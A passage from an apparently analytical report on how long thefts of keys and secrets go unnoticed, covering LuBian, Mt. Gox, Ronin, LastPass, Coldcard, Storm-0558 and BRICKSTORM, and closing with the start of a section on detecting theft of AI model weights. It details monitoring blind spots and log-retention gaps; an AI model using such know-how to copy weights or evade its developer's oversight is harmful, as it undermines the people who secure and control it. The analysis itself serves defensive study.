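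Two days later Arkham (2025) said that these were the coins stolen from LuBian. The transfers are public, so anyone can follow the coins from LuBian's wallets to the addresses that received them in 2020, and then to new addresses in June and July 2024. In its August report, Arkham had still called the holder "the hacker". If the government took control of the coins through the 2024 transfers, as seems likely, that label was already a year out of date.

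The US government has not explained how it got the coins. Its announcement says Chen held the private keys and the coins are now in US custody, but doesn't mention the theft in between. The Department of Justice's complaint places the coins "at virtual currency addresses known to the government".

In November 2025, the Chinese agency alleged that the United States may have taken the coins itself in 2020. According to Bloomberg's *China Accuses US of Orchestrating $13 Billion Bitcoin Hack* (2025), the agency argued that the coins had moved late and quietly, which suggested a government rather than ordinary criminals. The coins had in fact sat almost untouched for three and a half years.

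This is weak evidence. A criminal may well leave a fortune alone if he fears that spending it will expose him, and about 80,000 bitcoins that someone took from Mt. Gox in 2011 have never moved. US possession of the coins in 2025 doesn't show who took them in 2020, because investigators could have got the keys from the thief. The Rage reports that the United States denies the allegation. The government could end the speculation by explaining how it obtained the coins, but we can't infer much from its silence, because prosecutors often keep such methods secret so that they can reuse them.

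The forfeiture case may eventually reveal how the US government got the coins. Bloomberg's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) describes dozens of claimants. Some are victims of terrorist attacks who have won US judgments against Iran and argue that LuBian mined the coins there. Prosecutors say the coins' connection to Iran is tenuous. LuBian has filed a claim, and so has Chen, whom Cambodia handed over to China in January 2026. In March his lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the case and to make the government say how it got the coins. Prosecutors answered that he has no standing to ask. They had also rejected claims from hundreds of people who say they were robbed in the scams, according to ICIJ's *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure*.

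The route of the coins is clear, but who signed the transfers in 2020 is not. The signatures would look the same in a hack, an inside job or a government operation, the three possibilities that Ari Redbord of TRM Labs raised with Bloomberg.

### Mt. Gox: a shortfall in private books

Mt. Gox, a bitcoin exchange in Tokyo, handled about 70% of the world's bitcoin trading at its peak. It stopped withdrawals on 7 February 2014, and on 24 February a leaked internal document put its losses at 744,408 bitcoins. Four days later the exchange filed for bankruptcy protection and announced that about 850,000 bitcoins were missing, roughly 750,000 of which belonged to customers. It soon found 200,000 in an old wallet, which left about 650,000 unaccounted for.

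The thefts from Mt. Gox had begun years earlier, with the loss of 80,000 bitcoins in March 2011. The main theft began that September, when a thief copied the file containing the private keys to the exchange's hot wallet. Customers kept depositing coins into addresses whose keys he had, and by the middle of 2013 he had taken about 630,000.

These details come mainly from Kim Nilsson, a programmer in Tokyo who began publishing his reconstruction with a small group called WizSec in 2015. US prosecutors gave a similar account in 2023, when they unsealed charges against two Russians, Alexey Bilyuchenko and Aleksandr Verner, whom they accuse of stealing about 647,000 bitcoins from Mt. Gox, starting in September 2011.

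Customers could not see the theft because the balances on their screens came from Mt. Gox's own database. Suppose a customer deposited ten bitcoins. The coins went to an address on the public ledger, and the database credited the customer with ten. If the thief then took the coins, the database still showed ten. The customer could also sell them to another customer, because such sales changed only the database. Newer customers' deposits could cover older customers' withdrawals, so the loss would show only when customers tried to withdraw more than the exchange had left.

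The thief's copy of the key file generated some of the same new addresses as the exchange's copy, so Mt. Gox's software wrongly recorded some of the stolen coins in its database as deposits. According to Nilsson, it credited customers with about 40,000 bitcoins that the exchange had just lost.

To find the shortfall from outside, an analyst needs to know how much the exchange holds on the ledger and how much it owes its customers. Neither total was available during the theft, because Mt. Gox did not publish a list of its addresses and its debts were recorded in a private database. After the collapse, someone leaked records of customers' trades, deposits and withdrawals. Nilsson matched the amounts and times of the deposits and withdrawals to transfers on the ledger to identify Mt. Gox's addresses. He then compared the total those addresses had held at each date with what the exchange owed.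 The gap opened in 2011 and widened until the addresses held almost nothing.

In June 2011, after a separate hack had shaken confidence in Mt. Gox, its chief executive, Mark Karpelès, moved 424,242 bitcoins in a single transfer to show that he still had them. The transfer was good evidence that he controlled the coins that day, but it did not show how many he owed. The main theft began about three months later.

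The exchange's own explanation for its losses also turned out to be wrong. It blamed transaction malleability, a flaw that let someone change a payment's identifying number without changing the payment itself. A dishonest customer could then claim that a withdrawal had failed and ask for it again. Christian Decker and Roger Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich tested this explanation in *Bitcoin Transaction Malleability and MtGox* (2014). Since January 2013, their computers on the network had stored conflicting versions of the same payment, which the ledger itself doesn't keep. They found that such attacks could have taken at most about 386 bitcoins from all victims together before Mt. Gox stopped withdrawals. Their records did not cover 2011 or 2012, but a flaw that accounted for so little in the following year was unlikely to explain a loss of 650,000.

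### Ronin: six days in plain view

Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for its online game *Axie Infinity*. Players brought money in through a bridge, a program that held their coins on Ethereum and issued matching coins on Ronin. To withdraw, they gave up the Ronin coins and the bridge released the originals. The total held on Ethereum and the total issued on Ronin were both public, so private books cannot explain the delay in noticing the theft.

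Nine computers, called validators, supervised the Ronin bridge, and any withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. Sky Mavis ran four. The attackers, whom the FBI later identified as North Korean, broke into the company and took over those four. They got the fifth signature by exploiting a permission from the Axie DAO, which represented the game's players. In November 2021 the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

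On 23 March 2022 the attackers used the five signatures to approve two withdrawals, one of 173,600 ether and one of 25.5 million USDC, a stablecoin. Together these were worth about $540 million, nearly everything the bridge held in those two currencies. The bridge's address was well known and publicly labelled. For the next six days, anyone who compared the bridge's ether with the amount Ronin had issued would have found most of it missing.

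Nobody publicly recognised the Ronin theft until 29 March, when a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and could not because the bridge no longer had enough. Sky Mavis investigated and announced the theft the same day. It later admitted that it had lacked a proper system for tracking large outflows from the bridge. Before the theft was discovered, the thieves had exchanged the stolen stablecoins for ether, which the stablecoins' issuer could not freeze.

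Rich users and trading firms make large withdrawals from bridges, so a large withdrawal is not suspicious in itself. But the Ronin theft nearly emptied the bridge, and an automatic alarm on its balance would have gone off within minutes.

### What recognition needs

A ledger doesn't record whether the owner objected to a transfer. Milk Sad's *Update #13* (2025) describes another case, in which unknown people emptied more than 227,000 small bitcoin wallets with weak keys, mostly between December 2023 and January 2025. The researchers suspected theft but called this an unconfirmed theory, because it is hard to know whether such transfers were authorised "until the real owner comes forward and declares it a theft".

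An outsider can suspect a theft only if they are watching the blockchain and know whose addresses the coins left. Confirming the suspicion usually requires a victim or customer who complains. At Binance, all of this happened in just over an hour.

| Theft | First coins taken | First public report of the theft | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| LuBian | 28 December 2020 | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 7 months |
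| Mt. Gox (main theft) | September 2011 | 24 February 2014 | About 2 years 5 months |
| Ronin | 23 March 2022 | 29 March 2022 | 6 days |

Two of these lags depend on which date is used. If Reitter's report of a suspicious withdrawal counted as disclosure, LuBian's lag would be about 3 years 4 months. The Mt. Gox lag is measured from the start of a theft that lasted nearly two years, and for the last coins stolen it was well under a year.

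Today's monitoring would almost certainly have caught the Ronin theft the same day. The direct evidence is a second loss from the same bridge on 6 August 2024, when a faulty update let outsiders withdraw about $12 million. Friendly hackers alerted the Ronin team, which stopped the bridge about 40 minutes after the first suspicious transfer. A cap on withdrawal size limited the loss, and those who took the coins returned them.

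Mt. Gox is a harder case. Analysts now label the wallets of every large exchange, and many exchanges regularly publish statements of their reserves, so outsiders would probably see the coins dwindle if the same theft happened today. But they wouldn't know what this meant without reliable figures for what the exchange owed. When FTX, another exchange, collapsed in November 2022, it had a shortfall of about $8 billion, which its own managers had caused. Outsiders could watch its wallets, but they began to suspect the shortfall only after journalists obtained a balance sheet from its sister company. A slow theft from an exchange that doesn't check its own books, or doesn't publish them honestly, could still go unrecognised for months.

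Better wallet labels would have drawn attention to the LuBian theft sooner. In October 2025 the pool moved the 11,886 bitcoins it had saved. Arkham had labelled the wallets, so the move was in the news within about a day, as Finance Magnates reported. A transfer ten times as large would get at least as much attention now, and somebody would probably read the messages attached to the payments that followed.

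In 2020, analysts had labels for LuBian but no victim willing to complain in public. Its main address was already on public lists of mining addresses, and journalists had written about the pool that summer. If the US charges are true, the owner was a criminal with good reason to avoid the police, and even an innocent owner with machines in Iran might have worried about sanctions. Reitter saw no sign that LuBian's wallets regularly paid a large group of miners, so, unlike Mt. Gox and Ronin, it may not have had many customers waiting for their money. By contrast, the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a forfeiture case over Binance's coins 25 days after that theft, with the victim's help. If a victim in LuBian's position stayed silent today, analysts might have a suspicious withdrawal and no one to confirm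 that it was a theft, as Reitter did in 2024.

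## LastPass and Coldcard: compromised secrets that stayed invisible until used

LuBian's keys were easy to guess from the day its software generated them, but the ledger records only the day someone used them. Anyone could have guessed them earlier and left no trace there by not using them. Thefts from customers of the password manager LastPass and from owners of a device called Coldcard had a similar gap between when a key became unsafe and when a thief spent the coins.

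### LastPass: vaults copied in 2022, coins taken for years afterwards

LastPass keeps each customer's passwords and notes in an encrypted file called a vault, which the customer opens with a master password. Some customers also stored seed phrases there. A seed phrase is a list of words from which wallet software computes all of a wallet's private keys, so anyone who has it can take the wallet's coins.

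In August 2022 LastPass announced that intruders had stolen source code and technical information, and three weeks later it said they had not reached any vaults. On 30 November it told customers about a second incident. Criminals had used what was stolen in August to get encrypted copies of vaults, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site. TRM Labs' *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach* puts the number of copied vaults at roughly 30 million, though the customers still had their vaults and their coins.

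A thief with a copy of a vault can guess master passwords on his own computers, at millions of guesses per second, and LastPass cannot notice or block him. The main obstacle is that the software scrambles each password many times before using it, which slows every guess. LastPass raised the number of rounds over the years but seems to have left many older customers on the old settings. Many of the people who later lost coins were long-standing customers with simple master passwords.

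Investigators have linked these thefts to the breach:

| When | Amount | Who made the link |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2023 | $4.4 million, over 25 victims | ZachXBT |
| 30 January 2024 | $150 million, one victim | US Secret Service and FBI |
| Reported in 2024 | $5.4 million, over 40 addresses | ZachXBT |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Over $28 million | TRM Labs |
| September 2025 | About $7 million | TRM Labs |

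ZachXBT's figures come from Protos' *LastPass customer info leaked again after third-party data breach*. His $5.4 million may be part of TRM's $28 million. Without the $5.4 million, the rows add up to about $190 million. TRM thinks its share is "likely only a fraction" of the total, and in March 2025 Taylor Monahan, a security researcher, spoke of hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most of the known loss came from one theft. ZachXBT identified the victim as Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple. According to Paganini (2025), in *Feds seized $23 million in crypto stolen using keys from LastPass breaches*, US agents traced $23,604,815 of the stolen coins to several exchanges. Prosecutors filed a complaint to seize those coins in March 2025.

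### How firm the link to LastPass is

Monahan and another researcher, Nick Bax, first made the connection by interviewing dozens of people who had each lost at least six figures. None seemed to have suffered the attacks that usually precede such a theft, such as a hijacked email account or phone number. All of them had stored their seed phrases in LastPass's "Secure Notes" before the 2022 breaches. The thieves also cashed out in a similar way each time, quickly spreading the money over many accounts at different exchanges.

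This is hard to explain as coincidence. If one crypto owner in ten kept a seed phrase in LastPass, the chance that 25 unrelated victims all did would be one in 10^25. That calculation assumes the researchers found victims without regard to LastPass, which is probably untrue, because LastPass customers had more reason to come forward once the suspicion was public. But even a biased search would have turned up some victims who were robbed another way, such as through a hijacked phone.

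The Secret Service agent who wrote the seizure complaint had spoken to FBI agents investigating the breach. He stated that there was "probable cause" to believe the same attackers had robbed Larsen with a password from his vault. According to Red Sky Alliance, the agents found no sign of phishing or malware on victims' devices. Probable cause is enough to justify a seizure but is well short of proof at a trial. LastPass says nobody has shown it conclusive evidence connecting any crypto theft to the breach, though it has an interest in saying so because it could be liable for the losses.

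The link is very likely right for the thefts as a group but less certain for any single theft. The ledger provided only part of the evidence. TRM found that the thieves had loaded stolen bitcoin keys into the same wallet software, which left common features in the transactions. Those features suggest that the same people carried out the thefts, but they don't show where those people got the keys. TRM also could not establish who broke into LastPass.

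Larsen's coins were stolen 14 months after LastPass announced the second incident, and the September 2025 thefts came almost three years after the announcement. TRM attributes the delay to thieves cracking the vaults gradually, which makes sense because simple passwords are cracked first. The ledger can't confirm this, because the transfer would look the same whether the thief opened Larsen's vault the night before taking the coins or a year earlier.

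### Coldcard: keys that anyone could guess

The Coldcard is a hardware wallet, a small device that generates a wallet's seed (the number that a seed phrase encodes) and keeps it off the internet. In March 2021 its maker, the Canadian company Coinkite, shipped a fault that made the seeds guessable, so no one had to copy anything from Coldcard owners.

Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) explains that the device's seeds came from a software substitute instead of the circuit that produces random numbers from physical noise. When Coinkite moved seed generation to a new software library, it set an option to zero, intending to switch off the substitute. The library checked only that the option existed, not its value, so it used the substitute anyway. The substitute's output looks random, but it is computed from the chip's serial number and clock readings, and anyone who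 guesses those starting values can reproduce it. Earlier reviewers had confirmed that the firmware contained the code for the circuit, but had not checked that the seeds came from the circuit.

Engineers measure the strength of a key in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A fall from 128 bits to 40 divides that number by 2^88, or about 3 × 10^26. The table shows how long a thief would need to try every key at an assumed million guesses per second.

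| Strength | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^25 years | The intended design |
| 72 bits | 4.7 × 10^21 | 150 million years | Newer models, Coinkite's estimate |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 13 days | Older models, Coinkite's estimate |
| 32 bits | 4.3 × 10^9 | 72 minutes | Newer models, if the thief knows the clock readings and earlier calls to the generator |
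| 16.3 bits | 80,000 | Under a tenth of a second | Older models, in the worst case |

The last two rows come from *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware* by Block, a payments company unrelated to the news site The Block. The worst case assumes that the thief knows the chip's serial number and that one of the chip's clocks always starts from the same value. Block did not fully test any of this on real devices, and Coinkite calls its own estimates preliminary.

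A single computer may not manage a million guesses per second. Reitter estimated that searching LuBian's 32-bit keys would take a gaming machine a few days. At that speed, searching 40 bits would take one machine two or three years, or 256 machines a few days, which someone who expects to steal millions could afford.

As with LuBian's keys, the thief can check his guesses against the public ledger. He does not need to know who owns a Coldcard, and a single run through the possibilities can find many people's wallets. The copying at LastPass could have left an entry in the company's logs, but working out a Coldcard key leaves traces only on the thief's own computer, because he never touches the victim's device or Coinkite's systems.

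### The thefts of July and August 2026

The thefts started on 30 July 2026, or late on 29 July according to Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter. In the first wave, someone emptied 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes and took 1,082.65 bitcoins, worth about $70 million (The Hacker News, *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Flaw Linked to $70 Million Bitcoin Theft*, 2026). The thief must have collected the keys beforehand, because nobody could find that many by guessing in 41 minutes. We don't know how long the thief had held them.

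More waves followed within days. TRM Labs' *The Largest Hardware Wallet Exploit of 2026* (2026) and Grigera Naón (2026), in *Fortune*, give a total of about 1,816 bitcoins, worth $116 million, from over 5,200 addresses. Both relied on a running tally by the crypto firm Galaxy's research arm that included a fourth wave Galaxy had not confirmed. The Block's *Bitcoin losses from Coldcard hack could swell to $130 million* (2026) gives the confirmed part as 1,596 bitcoins from 7,300 addresses. By mid-August Galaxy had identified 1,779 bitcoins from more than 8,600 addresses, which it attributed to only 190 victims.

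Galaxy found another 58 addresses in September, but only because the thief made a mistake or stopped caring, and spent coins from them together with coins that Galaxy already knew were stolen. The Block's *Coldcard exploiter moves 45% of funds stolen from 'Wave 3' attacks* (2026) reports that these addresses, which probably also belonged to Coldcard victims, would bring the total to 1,806 bitcoins.

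The evidence that the firmware fault caused the thefts is strong but indirect. Coinkite admits the fault and Coldcard owners reported the losses, but as of early August nobody had publicly reconstructed a victim's seed and matched it to an emptied address. Galaxy warned that a sweep "looks the same as if a coin owner chose to move coins".

It is much harder to say who knew about the weak keys before 30 July. The fault was more than five years old by then, and the source code had been public throughout. Coinkite says it learned of the fault that day. It assumes someone used AI to find the fault in the code, although its own AI review had missed it a few weeks earlier. Galaxy searched the previous 30 days for transactions with the same unusual fee and format as the first wave and found none. This is some evidence that the thief didn't rehearse with similar transactions during that period. But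 someone could have worked out the keys in, say, 2023 and left the coins alone, or taken a few in payments that looked ordinary.

### Why a thief usually spends soon

A stolen or guessed key is worth something only while the coins are still there. The owner may move them to a new wallet, either for unrelated reasons or because he has heard of the weakness, and someone else with the same key may take them first. If these risks together come to 5% a month, the chance that the coins are still there after a year is 0.95^12, or 54%, so waiting that long makes sense only if the thief expects their value to nearly double.

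The risk from rival thieves was especially high for Coldcard, because anyone could find the same fault by reading the code. TRM noticed that the transactions differed from wave to wave, which suggests that several thieves may have been at work. Once the first wave was in the news, Coinkite was telling owners to generate new seeds and move their coins, so a thief who already had their keys had little reason to wait.

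A thief who wants to wait is usually better off taking the coins first, because at his own address they are safe from the original owner and from rival thieves, and he can decide later how to launder them. In early September, 82% of the stolen Coldcard coins were still at the addresses that first received them from the victims.

A thief can benefit from waiting in a few situations. He may expect the balance to grow, as with an exchange wallet that receives deposits every day. He may also have many keys and fear that using one will alert the owners of the rest, so it is best to gather as many as he can and use them all at once. The first Coldcard wave fits this pattern. LastPass is different because each vault has its own password, and a theft from one customer gave the others no clear warning. Monahan complained in 2025 that the company had still not told customers that their Secure Notes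 might be at risk. The thieves could therefore spend years cracking vaults and emptying wallets one after another.

Given these incentives, most thieves who have a usable key probably use it within days or weeks. The incentives are less useful for predicting when thieves will act if they need a long time to crack what they copied, and nobody has a list of stolen but unused keys to check these predictions against.

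### Effect on a count

Stolen keys that nobody has used yet don't affect a count of coin thefts, because the owners still have their money, but they matter a great deal when counting successful compromises. A compromise appears on the ledger only when someone spends the coins, and the recorded date is that of the spending. Larsen's loss appears in January 2024, although the data was copied in 2022.

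Suppose thieves obtain 100 keys every year and use 50 in the same year, 30 in the next and 20 in the year after that. By the end of 2025, they have used all 100 keys from 2023, 80 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. A researcher who somehow knew when each used key was compromised would see compromises fall by half from 2023 to 2025, although the actual number stayed the same.

Counting thefts by the date of spending avoids that false decline, since the total for 2025 is again 50 + 30 + 20 = 100. But this count lags behind changes in the number of keys stolen. If thieves had got 200 keys in 2025 instead of 100, the count for that year would be 100 + 30 + 20 = 150. Neither count includes keys that thieves never use.

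Counting thefts on the ledger can also overstate the number of intrusions. The LastPass breach led to dozens of separate thefts, and someone who saw only the ledger could mistake each one for an independent break-in.

Copying a key, like copying a document, leaves the public little to see until the thief uses the key. Thefts of cryptocurrency keys usually come to light eventually because the thief can profit only by making a public transfer. But a thief can use a key to other people's email, like the Microsoft key that spies used in 2023, without making a public transfer.

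## Storm-0558: a stolen Microsoft signing key and no record of how it was taken

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of the US commerce secretary, the US ambassador to Beijing and several hundred other people. They got in with a digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft, which calls the group Storm-0558, has never established when or how the hackers obtained the key.

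The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The government had set up the Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to investigate major incidents. The report is dated 20 March 2024, and the government published it on 2 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures in Government Email*.

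The hackers copied Microsoft's key and then used it to copy other people's mail. What investigators know about the two thefts is very different.

| | The signing key | The mail |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Microsoft | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts |
| When the thieves copied it | Some time between 2016 and May 2023 | May and June 2023 |
| Who noticed the copying | Nobody | The US State Department |
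| Surviving evidence of the copying | None found | Access logs |
| Disclosure lag | At least 57 days, possibly years | 57 days from the first known access |

### What the key could do

Opening a mailbox in Microsoft's cloud takes three steps.

1. The user proves who they are, usually with a password.
2. Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a short message that names the user, and signs it with a private signing key.
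3. The mail server checks the signature against the matching public key and opens the mailbox.

The mail server does not check the password again, so anyone with a copy of the signing key can forge a token for any user without knowing the password. As on a blockchain, a valid signature shows only that somebody had the key, but a forged token goes to Microsoft's own servers, where outsiders cannot see it.

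This key should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys for consumer and business accounts in a single list. It switched its mail system to that list in 2022, but its developers wrongly assumed that their software already checked which kind of key had signed a token, so the consumer key now also worked for business and government mail. The Board concluded that it gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service for organisations.

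If the thieves already had the key by 2022, it became far more valuable while they held it. Someone who steals a cryptocurrency key usually risks it becoming worthless, because the owner may move the coins. Microsoft could have made its key worthless by retiring it, as it had planned to do in March 2021. But it replaced consumer signing keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the procedure caused a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff about old keys. When the thieves used this one, it was about seven years old and more than two years past its planned retirement.

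The thieves used the key against only 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments, the House of Representatives, four foreign government bodies and three think tanks. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department, where investigators eventually identified 13 compromised accounts. Nobody has published a total for emails taken from all victims, and the number taken from British organisations is unknown. Microsoft believes the group limited itself to reduce the risk of detection. The timing also suggests the group had specific questions in mind, since several of the compromised State Department accounts belonged to officials preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing that June.

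### How the State Department noticed

The State Department paid for a premium Microsoft licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. The department's security team drew on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access to write its own alerts based on this log. The team listed the applications that normally opened the department's mail and set rules, including one called "Big Yellow Taxi", to warn them when an unfamiliar application opened mail or a familiar one behaved oddly.

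The team saw anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the Big Yellow Taxi rule raised several alerts the next day. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before. The team rated it a moderate event but investigated anyway, and contacted Microsoft the same day. The department later told the FBI that the intruders had been in its mailboxes since 13 June, two or three days before the team noticed them.

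As at Binance, the theft continued after it was noticed. The intruders were still reading the department's mail on 20 June, and Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June.

The same intruders were in the Commerce Department's mail from 6 June. The department, which did not have the premium licence, learned of them when Microsoft called on 23 June. Microsoft turned on the extra logging for victims after the discovery, but it had never collected the earlier records for customers who hadn't paid. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, later re-enacted the intrusion and concluded that the thieves could not have read mail this way without creating MailItemsAccessed entries. For most victims, then, nobody kept a record that would have shown the theft, although keeping one was technically possible.

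Paying for the log would not have been enough. The Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail because it is so large. British investigators had no such logs from the victims and could not check what Microsoft told them about earlier activity. They spent their first two days collecting victims' phones and other devices because Microsoft had suggested that the thieves were stealing tokens from the devices.

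Owners of personal accounts had even less information. Microsoft emailed Congressman Don Bacon to suggest that he change his password. He thought the email looked fraudulent, changed the password without using the link in it, and learned about the theft from the FBI a month later.

Microsoft found the other victims by searching its internal logs for uses of the stolen key. Once Microsoft had disabled the key, its own identity system no longer signed anything with it, so any new signature had to come from the thieves. This helped Microsoft recognise their activity, and the company believes it has identified everyone they targeted.

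The State Department's alert therefore exposed the thefts at 21 other organisations. The 22 detections were not independent, so counting them separately in a detection rate would be misleading. If the thieves had not targeted the State Department, the other victims might have kept losing mail without knowing it.

Microsoft dated the start of the thefts to 15 May, but the Board heard that they may have begun earlier. Microsoft kept standard logs for 30 days, so when the State Department called on 16 June, those logs went back only to 17 May. A mid-May start is supported by the group's first known server, which it set up on 15 May, and by the earliest malicious activity Microsoft found, which came within days of that. However, investigators could have missed an earlier server.

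### The search for the theft of the key

Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected people's devices. On 26 June it discovered that they were signing their own tokens. In the Board's chronology, this discovery comes, without explanation, two days after Microsoft disabled the key. Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the intruders had got the key, ranging from an insider who took it when it was created to a quantum computer that could break the encryption.

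In September 2023 the company published what looked like an answer. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) described this chain of events:

1. In April 2021 the signing system crashed and saved a snapshot of its memory, a "crash dump", which contained the key by mistake.
2. Staff moved the snapshot from the isolated signing system to a debugging system on the ordinary company network.
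3. Storm-0558 took over the account of an engineer who had access to the debugging system.
4. The group copied the snapshot and found the key in it.

Microsoft admitted at the time that it had no logs of the copying, because it had not kept them long enough. Soon afterwards it realised that it had no evidence for the first step either, because nobody had found a snapshot containing the key. It told the Board in November 2023 but did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it.

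Storm-0558 did compromise an engineer's account. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in April 2020, and it believes the group had already compromised the device of one of that company's engineers, who then received Microsoft credentials. Between April and August 2021 the group used this access to read documents and was particularly interested in how Microsoft's identity systems worked.

This makes the 2021 intrusion a plausible source of the stolen key. But Microsoft links it to the key largely because it is the only other Storm-0558 intrusion into its network that Microsoft knows of, and the key could have been stolen in one it missed. The group has been active since about 2000, and investigators link it to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA, so Microsoft probably has not seen everything the group did.

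Microsoft's "leading hypothesis" is still that the key left the signing system through operational errors and that the thieves reached it through an engineer's account. According to the Board, the company had come to consider the crash dump theory no more probable than the others. These positions are consistent if the key left in a file other than a crash dump. The 2021 intrusion is probably still the best guess, because it put the same group fairly close to the relevant systems, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. As of June 2026, Microsoft had added no findings to its post since the March 2024 correction.

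The thieves had the key for 21 to 25 months before its first known use if they took it in 2021, and for almost seven years if they took it soon after Microsoft created it. They could have used it to open consumer mailboxes that whole time, and earlier use would be hard to rule out because standard logs went back only a month. The Board also thought it was unresolved whether they had taken other keys.

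The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterward. For this key, that would have meant keeping records from 2016 until at least 2025. Long retention helps only if the log captures the copying. If the key did leave in a misplaced file, even a perfect log of the signing system might have shown only routine maintenance.

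### What Mandiant's cases show

Microsoft is an unusual victim and Storm-0558 an unusually capable thief, so a larger sample is a useful comparison. Mandiant's annual *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives statistics on the break-ins that the Google-owned security firm investigated for clients in 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had got themselves hired as remote IT workers.

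Mandiant also records how victims first learned of the intrusion.

| How the victim found out | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff noticed | 52% | 41% |
| An outside body told it | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker told it | 14% | 44% |

Almost half of the victims therefore learned of the intrusion from someone else. Ransomware gangs announce themselves, so their cases are weak evidence about quiet copying. If 44% of ransomware victims heard from the attacker, and those who did made up no more than 14% of all victims, then ransomware accounted for at most about a third of cases. Excluding ransomware would raise the share of victims told by an outside body from 34% to as much as 43%.

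The year-to-year changes are hard to interpret. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, attributes the longer dwell time to attackers' growing skill at evading defences. But espionage groups, whose intrusions last much longer, rose from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant saw, so the median could have risen even if no type of intruder had become harder to find. The share of victims who noticed the intrusion themselves rose from 43% to 52%. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, takes this as a sign that victims are getting better at detecting intrusions. That may be right, but the share would also have risen if outsiders had warned fewer victims.

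### BRICKSTORM: intrusions that outlast the logs

A median of 14 days still allows for some very long intrusions. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) described a series of break-ins at US law firms, technology companies and their suppliers, which they attributed to hackers probably linked to China. The intruders went undetected for a mean of 393 days. A few very long cases can raise a mean, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 122-day median for espionage.

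BRICKSTORM is the hackers' backdoor, a program that lets them return whenever they like. They installed it on network appliances and on the servers that manage a company's virtual machines (computers that exist only as software). Most of these appliances and servers cannot run the security software that watches ordinary computers, and companies often forget to include them in their equipment inventories.

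The intruders mainly wanted information. They read the mail of selected people, including developers and system administrators, and used valid passwords to log in to internal code repositories and download source code as ZIP files. In at least two cases they copied whole virtual machines, including some that held passwords. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside never ran. In one log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, the intruders deleted a copy 28 minutes after they started making it.

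In many cases investigators could not determine how the hackers first got in, because the intrusion had lasted longer than the victim kept its logs. Mandiant gives 90 days as the standard retention period, which leaves an investigator who starts on day 393 with no logs from the first ten months. In several cases the hackers had also removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups. A victim without such backups could have searched its systems and concluded that nothing had happened.

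Finding one BRICKSTORM victim did not lead investigators to the next, either, because the hackers used different internet addresses and different copies of the program for each victim. With Storm-0558, Microsoft could search for one key, and with stolen coins, analysts can follow the thieves' addresses. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expected companies to keep finding traces for at least two more years. The 393-day average is therefore probably based on only some of the cases.

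### Why cases that were found cannot show how many were missed

These statistics cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found. Suppose Mandiant investigates 100 intrusions in a year, with a median dwell time of 14 days. Its report would be the same whether there had been 110 intrusions in total or 1,000.

The missing cases also affect the median. If another 100 intrusions were never found, the median time to discovery over all 200 would be at least as long as the longest of the 100 known cases. The published median could even fall because detection got worse, since the slowest cases would drop out of it if they were no longer found at all.

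The 393-day average may be too low or too high for BRICKSTORM intrusions as a whole. It leaves out intrusions that nobody had found by September 2025, and some of those must be very long, which biases the average downward. But investigators looking for a particular backdoor are more likely to find intruders who stay for years than intruders who copy what they want and leave within a week, which biases it upward. We can't tell which effect is larger.

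The notification figures look more promising, because victims and outsiders are two separate sets of observers. If victims found 60 intrusions, outsiders found 50, and 30 were on both lists, then victims caught 60% of the intrusions outsiders found. If victims also caught 60% of all intrusions, the total would be 100, and 20 would be on neither list. But Mandiant publishes only who noticed first, so the overlap is unknown. The method also assumes that the intrusions outsiders miss are no harder for victims to find than the ones outsiders catch. Careful intruders evade both groups, so the estimate would usually be too low.

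Missing logs can hide data thefts, but they may also lead victims to report thefts that never happened. Mandiant warns that a victim who cannot show what the intruders took may have to assume the worst and disclose it. Such overreporting can happen only after someone has noticed the intrusion.

The notification figures show how much victims depend on outsiders to alert them to intrusions, and outsiders have much less to notice when a spy copies files and doesn't share them.

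## Copying model weights: what the owner could notice and what has come to light

A model keeps working for customers after a thief copies its weights, so no failed request exposes the theft the way a failed withdrawal did at Ronin. Only the developer and the companies that host its servers have records of who read or sent the files, so a stranger can't raise the alarm the way one did at Binance.

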